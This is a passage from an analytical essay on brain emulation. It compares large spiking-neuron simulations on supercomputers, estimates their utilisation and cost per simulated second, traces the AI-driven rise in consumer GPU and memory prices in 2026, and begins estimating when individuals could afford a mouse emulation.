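*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the Digital Brain, a network built at Fudan University with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The simulation was 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired seven times a second on average, 79 times slower at 15 spikes a second and 119 times slower at 30.

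The model may have only half as many separate connections as its reported synapse count. It has about 17 billion neurons in the cortex and the regions just below it, with 1,000 inputs each on average, and 69 billion in the cerebellum and brainstem, with 100 inputs each, for a total of about 24 trillion connections. The paper probably counts each connection twice because each one acts through two types of receptor, one fast and one slow.

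CerebroSim, from September 2026, has the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, which ranked first in the world in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*). Feng and colleagues report a sustained speed of 24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't say how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so the slowdown factor is unknown.

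The network needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Using all 18,432 nodes made the program nearly four times faster than using the minimum.

| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Digital Brain | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Hundreds of compartments | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Leaky integrate-and-fire |
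| Hardware | 145,728 nodes | 14,012 graphics processors in 3,503 nodes | 18,432 nodes |
| Slowdown factor | Up to 32 | 65 to 119 | Not reported |
| Source of the wiring | Random, within rules based on mouse databases | Random, guided by one person's MRI scans | Random, guided by MRI scans |

Even CerebroSim has at most 40% of a human brain's 250 to 500 trillion synapses. Wang and Aimone (2024) thought in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that the largest supercomputers were already roughly big enough to model every synapse. LineShine supports this, at least for memory. Each node has 576 gigabytes, so CerebroSim's minimum of 4,608 nodes provides about 27 bytes per synapse. At that rate, the full machine could hold about 490 trillion synapses.

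### Why none of these is an emulation

A minimal brain emulation has to match an accurate connectome synapse by synapse, and none of these networks does. The simulated mouse cortex takes its wiring from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Those databases combine measurements from many mice, so the wiring doesn't match that of any individual mouse.

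The simulation program, Neulite, adds further approximations. Its *Specifications and Limitations* says that Neulite places synapses at random wherever the rules allow and replaces each neuron's real output fibre with a simplified one. The program accepts only a constant electric current as outside input, so the simulated cortex received nothing like the signals from a mouse's eyes or whiskers. The simulation also covers only about 10 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

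The Digital Brain is closer to a model of an individual, because it is based on MRI scans of one of the paper's authors. But the model divides the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and a cube of cortex contains about 800,000 neurons. The scans show roughly how strongly two cubes are connected, but not in which direction, and the program picks the individual connections at random. The model can't contain the author's memories if they depend on which of his synapses are strong.

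Lu and colleagues adjusted the network until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those from one author's resting brain, reaching an average correlation of 0.93. They did the fitting on a version with only 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and found that larger networks with the same settings gave very similar signals. The correlation is weak evidence that the model works like his brain, because matching the scans is a poor test of the wiring if 200 million neurons do it about as well as 86 billion.

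They also tried a harder test, in which the author rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures. They fitted the input to the model's visual cortex and let the activity spread from there. The average correlation across the brain fell to about 0.5. The model's activity predicted his ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.575, but only through a formula trained on his real brain activity.

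CerebroSim draws its synapse strengths and delays from bell curves. Its synapses never change, and the other two networks don't learn either. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists had too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. The synapses in IBM's 2007 network did strengthen or weaken according to the timing of spikes, but the wiring was random, so the network contained nothing a mouse had learned.

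### How much of the rated speed do the programs use?

Utilisation is the sustained speed divided by the hardware's peak speed. Each LineShine node is rated at 120.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the 18,432 nodes CerebroSim used had a combined peak of 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a utilisation of 1.1%.

Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. The nodes that the team used had 92% of the supercomputer's theoretical peak of about 537 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so the simulation ran at about 1.5% of those nodes' peak speed. The figure usually given for Fugaku, 442 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, is its score on a standard benchmark.

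The Digital Brain used a much smaller share of its graphics processors' peak speed, which was about 9 trillion FLOP/s each. Lu and colleagues report that, with neurons firing seven times a second, each processor reached 150 billion FLOP/s (1.7% of peak) while calculating the currents into each neuron and 54 billion (0.6%) while updating the voltages, but only 2 to 3 billion (about 0.03%) while delivering spikes to synapses.

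The paper gives no overall operation count, but it can be roughly estimated. If each neuron takes 30 operations per one-millisecond step, and each spike takes two operations at every synapse it crosses, a second of brain activity requires about 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. The cluster took 65 seconds to simulate that second, so it sustained about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, or 0.04% of its peak. At the measured speeds, delivering the spikes would take roughly 19 of the 65 seconds, and updating the neurons would take two or three. The processors probably spent most of the remaining time exchanging spikes or waiting for the slowest processors to finish.

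Memory bandwidth also explains only part of the running time. Each graphics processor could read a terabyte a second, so reading only the synapses that spikes crossed, in one continuous stream, would have taken about a tenth of a second. But the synapses that a spike reaches are scattered through memory, and a graphics processor fetches memory in blocks, so most of each block is wasted. The running times calculated earlier for a mouse emulation assumed continuous reading, and real programs could easily be ten times slower.

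The mouse cortex simulation avoided much of this because its neurons are complicated. Once a core has fetched the data for one neuron, it has hundreds of compartments to compute before it needs more data. CerebroSim uses simple neurons, but it keeps the synapses in the fastest memory on each node, fetches the next ones while it works on the current ones, and sends most spikes while other calculations are running. It also runs on processors with large caches and many independent cores, which handle scattered data better than graphics processors do.

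### Arithmetic per synapse

The next table shows each network's sustained speed divided by its number of synapses. The last column shows that figure multiplied by the slowdown factor, which is the speed per synapse the same program would need to run in real time.

| Run | Peak speed of the hardware used (FLOP/s) | Sustained speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Sustained FLOP/s per synapse | FLOP/s per synapse for real time |
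|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 7.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.5% | 280,000 | 9 million |
| Digital Brain, seven spikes a second | 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | about 0.04% | about 1 | about 70 |
| CerebroSim | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.1% | 240 | Unknown |

The theoretical estimates for a spiking network that updates every synapse at every step were 10,000 to 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse. The Digital Brain needs only about 70 FLOP/s per synapse because its synapses are very simple and need arithmetic only when a spike arrives. That supports the low, event-driven estimates of the arithmetic. But the network ran 65 times slower than real time on hardware rated to do nearly 40 times the arithmetic that real-time simulation required, so the operation count was a very poor guide to its speed.

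CerebroSim's 240 FLOP/s per synapse is harder to interpret. The simplest event-driven model of a network that size, with neurons firing once a second, would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to run in real time, and CerebroSim sustained 17 times as much. It may have run in real time or faster, though Feng and colleagues don't claim that it did. More likely, its neurons fire more than once a second, its time steps are shorter than a millisecond, or the random background input to each neuron takes a lot of arithmetic.

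The mouse cortex simulation needs 9 million FLOP/s per synapse, a hundred times more than even the 80,000 estimate. Nearly all of the arithmetic goes into the compartments, so it is better to compare by neuron. Each neuron needs about 26 billion FLOP/s to run in real time. For a neuron with 300 compartments, Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, at 1,000 operations per compartment, gives 0.3 billion FLOP/s if those operations cover a millisecond, or 3 billion if they cover a tenth of a millisecond. The measured figure is therefore about 9 to 90 times higher than the formula gives.

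There are several possible reasons. Real neurons have many more types of ion channel than the two in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and the compartments affect one another, so the program has to solve for the whole branching cell at every step. The calculation also combines an estimated speed with an upper limit on the running time, and could be off by a factor of two or so. Even so, the estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s for a detailed mouse emulation with 10,000 compartments per neuron now looks low. At the rate measured on Fugaku, 70 million neurons with only a few hundred compartments each would already need 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. (This overstates the need somewhat, because most of the neurons outside the cortex are small cerebellar cells with few branches.)

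Wang and Aimone speculate that learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons require more computing resources than synapses in a brain simulation. The Fugaku run suggests that realistic dendrites alone are enough to cause this.

### What a simulated second costs

Japan spent roughly $1 billion developing and building Fugaku. If the machine runs continuously for six years, it costs about $5.30 a second, and the nodes used in the mouse cortex run cost $4.80 a second. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, each simulated second of mouse cortex costs about $155, and a simulated hour $560,000.

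The price of the Digital Brain's cluster is harder to guess. If each node with four graphics processors cost $40,000, including its share of the networking equipment, the 3,503 nodes cost $140 million. Spread over six years, that is 74 cents a second, so one simulated second costs about $48 at the lowest firing rate and $88 at the highest. A simulated hour costs at least $170,000. These figures exclude electricity, buildings and staff, and they would double if the machines lasted only three years or stood idle half the time.

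Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts when it runs a demanding benchmark. At that power, one simulated second of mouse cortex would use about 245 kilowatt-hours, as much as a typical American home uses in eight days. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would add about $24 to the $155. Actual consumption was probably lower because most of the arithmetic units were idle.

At these rates, $3,000 would pay for about 19 seconds of the mouse cortex or a minute of the Digital Brain, if such machines could be rented. The Digital Brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons but is cheaper per second because its neurons are simpler. A hobbyist's choice of neuron model could therefore affect the cost more than the choice of species.

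### What a home computer is likely to achieve

IBM's 2007 run is a useful guide because its 4,096 processors had a combined peak of about 11 trillion FLOP/s, a tenth of the peak of an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. The run used about 0.5% of that 11 trillion, by a rough count that assumes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond and ten for each spike at each synapse. But the machine had a terabyte of memory, 32 times as much as the card, and its memory chips could together deliver data several times faster than the card's.

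The fly simulation on an RTX 3070 Ti used about 0.1% of the card's rated speed. The macaque visual cortex model that ran on a single card used perhaps 0.01%, but that card spent most of its arithmetic regenerating synapses, which an emulation would have to store instead. The Digital Brain used 0.04%, a figure lowered by long waits for other processors. A few cards in one computer would wait much less.

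A realistic estimate for a home computer should therefore assume that a network of point neurons runs at 0.1 to 1% of the hardware's rated 32-bit speed, and a model with hundreds of compartments per neuron at 1 to 2%. A skilled programmer might beat these figures for a particular network, but the teams that ran the largest simulations were also skilled and had strong reasons to make their programs fast.

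These percentages apply only to the arithmetic that a program has to do, which for a mouse is the event-driven minimum of 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. At 0.1 to 1% utilisation, running such an emulation in real time would take hardware rated at 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or about 2 to 20 RTX 5090s. Dividing the 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s estimate for a mouse by 0.1% would overstate the hardware needed, because that estimate counts updates to every synapse at every step, and the programs with the lowest utilisation skip nearly all of those updates.

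Home computers are far too slow to run large models of more detailed neurons in real time. The program Neulite runs on anything from a bank-card-sized Raspberry Pi to a supercomputer, so a hobbyist could try a small piece of the mouse cortex model at home. But if a graphics-card version of Neulite reached 2% of an RTX 5090's speed, it would simulate only about 80 of these neurons in real time.

The measured memory use is also higher than the eight bytes per synapse assumed earlier. The Digital Brain's processors had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or about nine bytes for each of its 24 trillion connections. CerebroSim needed up to 27 bytes per synapse for the whole brain. However, a quarter of the brain fitted on 576 nodes, which is about 13 bytes per synapse if that quarter had a quarter of the synapses. Part of the extra memory holds the indexes each processor needs to handle spikes from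 all the others, so a home machine with fewer processors would need less memory for them. At 9 to 13 bytes per synapse, a mouse emulation would need 2 to 3 terabytes, the memory of about 60 to 90 RTX 5090s.

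## How fast is computing getting cheaper for an individual buyer?

A mouse emulation would need sixty to ninety top gaming cards, far more than a hobbyist can afford, so running one at home has to wait for cheaper hardware. Hardware is currently getting more expensive for individual buyers, although AI companies got about 49% more computing speed per dollar each year from 2023 to 2025. An RTX 5090 now costs more than three times its 2025 launch price, and ordinary computer memory costs eight or nine times what it did in May 2025. The AI boom caused both increases.

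### What AI companies get for a dollar

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation. A $2,000 card that does 100 trillion FLOP/s gives 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 49% a year, that is 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. Small differences in doubling time have a large effect over a decade. Growth at 49% a year multiplies price-performance by 54 in that time, while doubling every 2.5 years multiplies it by 16.

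The 49% growth rate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It combined sales estimates, prices and peak speeds for 24 AI chips, and gave more weight to the chips that buyers spent more on. The average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> at the end of 2025. (Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits each one uses, so the later figure equals about 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits.) The 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

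Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. The trend therefore rests largely on one change of chip generation, which is weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2040s.

Hobbyists can't get these prices either. They are what large companies pay for the chip alone, without the server, and for Google's and Amazon's own chips they are closer to the manufacturing cost. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and brain simulations reach at most 1 or 2% of them.

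Part of the gain also comes from arithmetic on shorter numbers. Epoch AI's figures show Nvidia's GB300 providing about a third more computing power per dollar than the GB200, although Nvidia rates the two chips at the same 16-bit speed. The difference seems to come from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for AI models but too imprecise for simulating a neuron's voltage. GB300s made up just over half of spending at the end of 2025. Counting them at their 16-bit speed would lower the average from 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> to about 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar.

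At 32 bits, performance per dollar has not improved recently. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and cost about $26,000 in 2025, which is 2.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. The newer GB200 does about 80 trillion, but Epoch AI's figures imply a price of around $37,000, or 2.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. Gaming cards do much more 32-bit arithmetic per dollar.

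Price-performance improved more slowly over the longer record. In an earlier study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the cards that AI researchers used, though part of that faster rate may reflect researchers choosing better cards over time. It doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value card on sale each month, which is probably closest to the rate a bargain-hunting hobbyist would see.

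### What a home buyer pays in late 2026

The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. The cheapest American listing was $4,288 in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). It rose above $5,000 by mid-September and was $6,599 by 15 November, the latter according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The card's speed per dollar has therefore fallen by about 70% since launch.

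Prices of cheaper cards have risen less. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compared the lowest prices in ten countries and found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. Even the RTX 5050, Nvidia's entry-level card, went from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month.

The table's prices for the two AMD cards are from August, so they have probably risen since. The price of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, is from a headline at Wccftech (2026).

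| Hardware | Price | Memory | Reading speed | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 9060 XT | $449 | 16 GB | 0.3 TB a second | 5.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $28 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | $719 | 16 GB | 0.6 TB a second | 6.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $45 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $6,599 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB a second | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $206 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | $13,250 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB a second | 0.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $138 |
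| Main memory for a desktop PC | $1,000 | 64 GB | about 0.1 TB a second | None | $16 |

The AMD cards are less of a bargain than they look, because their rated speeds assume that the card can pair up operations, and many programs don't allow this. A buyer would also need twice as many of them as RTX 5090s to hold the same network, which means more computers to plug them into and more spikes to send between cards.

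None of these cards is much better value than those of 2022. The RTX 4090 launched that year at $1,599 with 83 trillion FLOP/s, or 5.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, and the RTX 5090 offered almost exactly the same at its launch price. Over the same period, price-performance more than doubled for AI companies.

Main memory has risen the most in price. One 64-gigabyte kit cost $131 in May 2025 and $1,245 in late October 2026, according to MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*. BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026) lists cheaper kits of the same size at about $1,000 in November. Larger kits can cost more per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* reported a price of $3,399 for 128 gigabytes in August. The 1.8 terabytes needed for a mouse's synapses would have cost about $3,700 at the May 2025 price and about $28,000 at the cheapest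 November price. Server memory modules are often even more expensive.

At early 2025 prices, $3,000 would have covered an RTX 5090 and 64 gigabytes of memory. It now buys a PC with a mid-range card and perhaps the same amount of memory. For $30,000, an enthusiast can buy four RTX 5090s, with 128 gigabytes of graphics memory in total, and a modest computer to put them in.

Desktops with large shared memory are an alternative, because the graphics processor can use all of it. Nvidia's DGX Spark, built around its GB10 chip, launched in October 2025 at $3,999 with 128 gigabytes. Apple's Mac Studio offered 512 gigabytes for about $9,500 in March 2025 and could read from memory at 0.8 terabytes a second. Four Mac Studios, at a total of about $38,000, could have held a mouse's synapses. Both machines launched before most of the rise in memory prices.

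Used data-centre cards have no list price, but buyers can estimate their value from rents. In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed Nvidia's V100, a 2017 card with up to 32 gigabytes, for as little as 5 cents an hour. A card that drew 300 watts would use about 3 cents of cheap industrial electricity in that hour, leaving its owner 2 cents, or less than $200 a year. At that return, the card is worth a few hundred dollars at most. But data-centre cards usually have no fans of their own, and many need special sockets. Newer used cards aren't losing value as they usually do. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the hourly rent of an H100 rose 22% in the month to 7 September, to $3.28, four years after the chip's launch.

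### Rent and electricity

Rental prices vary widely, even for the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate for an H100 at $3.53 an hour in mid-October. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), also from EconoTimes, put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where people and small firms rent out their own machines, are at the low end. The figures below for the RTX PRO 6000 and GB10 are typical rates from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. The RTX 5090 figure is the lowest listing on GPUTable, and the AMD MI300X figure is the lowest in *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*.

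| Processor | Memory | Rent per hour | Rent per terabyte of memory per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | $9.52 | $53 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | $2.74 to $3.53 | $34 to $44 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | about $1.40 | $15 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | from $0.14 | $4 |
| Nvidia GB10 | 119 GB usable | $0.37 | $3 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | from $0.50 | $3 |

The lowest-priced listings are a poor basis for a plan, because there may be only one machine at that price and its owner may be able to withdraw it at short notice. Processors in different people's buildings also can't exchange spikes quickly enough to run one brain in real time. These limits matter little for many small, separate emulations, such as those of flies.

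Renting currently looks unusually attractive. The $6,599 price of an RTX 5090 would pay for more than five years of continuous use at the lowest rental rate, or 16 months at four times that rate. The remaining reasons for a hobbyist to buy one are privacy and gaming.

Electricity is a smaller expense, and price-performance figures usually leave it out, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts. At 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, running it costs 10 cents an hour, or about $900 for a year of continuous use. The cheapest rental listings are barely above that hourly cost, so renting out a card at those prices can make sense only where power is cheap or the owner has already written off the card.

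A home's electricity supply could be a bigger problem than the electricity bill. The 55 cards that could hold a mouse's synapses would draw up to 32 kilowatts, more than many houses can get from their supply. A server with two terabytes of main memory needs only about a kilowatt, so a hobbyist who can accept slower runs could power one from an ordinary socket for about $1,600 a year in electricity.

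### Why AI made home computers dearer

Graphics cards, PCs and AI servers all use DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Their DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to almost $200 billion, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

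Cloud companies are outbidding other buyers for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Manufacturers are therefore moving production from PC memory to server memory, so the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027. Graphics memory is also short because AI chips are driving demand for GDDR7, the kind in the RTX 5090, while factories give priority to servers (蘇, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 2026).

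Some gaming cards end up in data centres. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) describes this happening with the card that hobbyists would most like to buy. Gamers' purchases used to fund the development of chips that scientists could then use cheaply. Gamers now compete with AI companies for the same chips, and a private person with a brain emulation would have lower priority than either.

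Flash storage prices have risen less, by 50 to 100% as of August, according to TechSpot (2026). A solid-state drive is therefore still the cheapest place to store a mouse's synapses for anyone who can tolerate a slow emulation. But contract prices for flash were due to rise another 15 to 20% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

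TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, though more slowly each quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly ranges compound to a further rise of 8 to 31% in 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to settle earlier, around the middle of that year.

Memory was getting cheaper only slowly even before the shortage. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that the price fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020. After 2010, however, it fell by only 15% a year in one dataset and 12% in another. At those rates, a tenfold fall would take 14 years and more than 18 years, respectively. The price of MemRadar's 64-gigabyte kit rose nearly tenfold in 17 months. If it now fell by 15% a year, it would return to its May 2025 price in about 2040.

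### How the 2008 forecast turned out

Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated two trends to estimate when $1 million would buy enough computing speed for each level of emulation detail. The cautious trend followed commodity computers and implied about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per dollar in 2023. The optimistic trend followed supercomputers and implied 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per dollar in 2019. A spiking network of the human brain, which their roadmap lists as needing 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, would reach the $1 million price in 2042 on the cautious trend or 2019 on the optimistic one. A mouse network would reach it in 2023 or 2008.

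The supercomputer dates are based on a wrong price, $1 million for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 2008. Roadrunner, the machine that reached that speed, cost about $100 million. An appendix to the roadmap uses the right price, and its formula gives 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar in 2019 and 10<sup>12</sup> in 2026. Correcting the mistake makes every date in the supercomputer column about seven years later.

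| Date | Commodity formula | Supercomputer formula, with the right price | What buyers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> (RTX 4090, 32-bit) |
| End of 2025 | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> (average AI chip, 16-bit) |
| November 2026 | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> (RTX 5090, 32-bit) |

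On all three dates, buyers got more computing for their money than the commodity formula predicted and less than the supercomputer formula did. The formulas use 2007 dollars, each worth about 1.6 of today's, but the gaps are so large that inflation hardly matters.

Buyers did better than the commodity line because of graphics processors. The line was based on ordinary processors, but Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in a footnote that gaming cards might already offer a billion FLOP/s for 20 cents. That is 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, about 1,500 times the commodity line's figure for 2008 and nearly 500 times the corrected supercomputer line's. They added that emulations could gain several orders of magnitude if programmers could make them run on such hardware. This has proved broadly right for simple neurons.

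This was a single jump, however, and graphics cards' lead over the commodity line has shrunk since. The line, which is the cautious forecast, started far too low but then rose too fast. It doubles every 1.9 years, while Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics cards. The best cards were about 75 times above the line in 2022, but the RTX 5090 at its present price is only five times above it.

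Precision explains much of the remaining lead. The floating-point tests behind the roadmap's estimates use 64-bit numbers, and manufacturers deliberately make gaming cards slow at 64-bit arithmetic. The RTX 4090 does it at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed. That gives 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, almost exactly on the commodity line. An emulation doesn't need 64-bit precision, so the card's lead at 32 bits still counts for this purpose.

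The supercomputer line was too steep because its slope came from the speed of the world's fastest machines, which had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years. Some of that growth came from building machines with more processors, which doesn't make computing cheaper, and the growth has since slowed. El Capitan, from 2024, cost about $600 million and gives roughly 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per dollar at 64 bits, less than 1% of what the corrected formula predicted.

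The roadmap's predicted dates for a mouse were reasonable if only arithmetic speed counts. At 20 cents per billion FLOP/s, $1 million of gaming cards in 2008 had a rated speed five times what the roadmap required for a mouse. The 2019 date for a human was clearly wrong, since $1 million of average AI chips at the end of 2025 had only about a tenth of the required speed. The 2042 date, for commodity computers, could prove too late.

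The memory forecast was much less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019, which is 12.5 cents per gigabyte. Even at the lowest price of May 2025, that much memory would have cost $16 million, and at November 2026 prices it would cost $125 million. They had assumed memory would keep getting ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, but that trend was ending when they made the forecast.

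### Where prices could go from here

The main argument for continued growth of 40 or 50% a year is that AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, which funds new designs and factories and gives buyers a strong incentive to find cheaper suppliers. Nvidia also has high profit margins, so it could cut its prices. Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar at the price Google pays, two and a half times the average for AI chips. If competition brought other chips close to that figure, buyers would get several years' worth of progress at once.

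Physical limits and manufacturing costs suggest that computing per dollar will grow more slowly. Chipmakers have gained a lot of performance by using numbers with fewer bits, but there is little left to cut below 4 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom expected heat to become the main obstacle for very large machines. The stacked memory in AI chips became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, before the worst of the shortage, because taller stacks are harder to make.

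The roadmap also warned that growth might end if the market changed, for example through weaker demand, or that consumer computing might become less suited to emulation. Something like the second has happened, because demand from AI companies surged. New AI chips put most of their extra capacity into multiplying large blocks of low-precision numbers, while an emulation mostly needs a lot of memory with fast access to scattered locations.

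AI could make computing get cheaper faster by helping to design chips. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange components on its TPUs since 2020, and in 2025 it said that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Better AI should find more improvements like these, and could shorten design work that now takes years. But the chips would still have to be manufactured, and a new factory takes about three years to build. The first chips would also go to data centres. So far, AI has sharply raised the prices that individuals pay.

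AI may help hobbyists sooner through software than through hardware. Point-neuron networks run at only 0.1 to 1% of a machine's rated speed, so a program that used memory more efficiently could speed them up as much as years of hardware progress would, and anyone could download it the day it came out.

An AI bust would probably help a hobbyist most. The memory market has swung between shortage and glut for decades, because manufacturers build factories when prices are high and the new supply arrives all at once. If AI companies cut their spending just as new factories opened, memory could fall back to its 2025 price within a year or two, and data centres would sell off thousands of used processors. But AI may instead become so profitable that cloud companies keep outbidding other buyers for a decade.

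Three cases cover most of this range for the purpose of dating emulations. They are judgements rather than model forecasts, and the middle one seems most likely. The doubling times apply to the 32-bit speed per dollar of consumer hardware, starting from about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, which the cheaper cards still offer.

| Case | Speed per dollar doubles every | Price of memory |
|---|---|---|
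| Slow | 3 years | Stays near the late 2026 level until 2030, then falls tenfold in 18 years |
| Middle | 2.5 years | Returns to the May 2025 level by about 2031, then falls tenfold in 14 years |
| Fast | 1.7 years | Returns to the May 2025 level by about 2029, then falls tenfold every 5 years |

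## When could an individual afford to run a mouse, a monkey or a human?

If prices follow the middle case, $30,000 will buy the hardware for the simplest model of a mouse brain in about 2028, and $3,000 will buy it in about 2036. A $3,000 computer won't be able to run a more detailed mouse model until the 2040s. Hobbyists probably won't be able to afford to run a macaque or human brain until after 2050, although a small company could afford the simplest macaque model in the early 2030s.

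All these dates are original arithmetic from cited inputs, not published forecasts, and they cover hardware alone.

### The formula

When the price of computing halves at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

years to wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(cost today ÷ budget)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the buyer needs. If a machine costs eight times the budget, the buyer needs three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

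Our example is a buyer with $3,000 who wants to run a mouse emulation with five compartments per neuron and pays what AI companies paid for computing power at the end of 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the emulation needs 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and the upper figure is the safer one. The price comes from Epoch AI's data.

- Speed needed: 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s
- Speed that $3,000 buys: 3,000 × 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s
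- Shortfall: 10<sup>16</sup> ÷ (2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 37
- Doublings needed: log<sub>2</sub>(37) = 5.2
- Wait: 5.2 × 1.7 = 8.9 years at the recent rate, or 5.2 × 2.5 = 13 years at the slower rate of the longer record

Counting from the end of 2025, the mouse becomes affordable in late 2034 or at the end of 2038.

No hobbyist can buy at those prices. The cheaper gaming cards of late 2026 offer about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, which makes the shortfall 67-fold and moves the slower date to early 2042. The buyer also needs memory and the rest of a computer. If half the money goes on processors, the shortfall doubles again and the date becomes 2044, more than five years later than the original estimate.

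### What the machine would need

The date table below uses three levels of detail. The simplest is an event-driven network of point neurons, the next is the five-compartment model, and the most detailed is the electrophysiology level, which here means hundreds or thousands of compartments per neuron.

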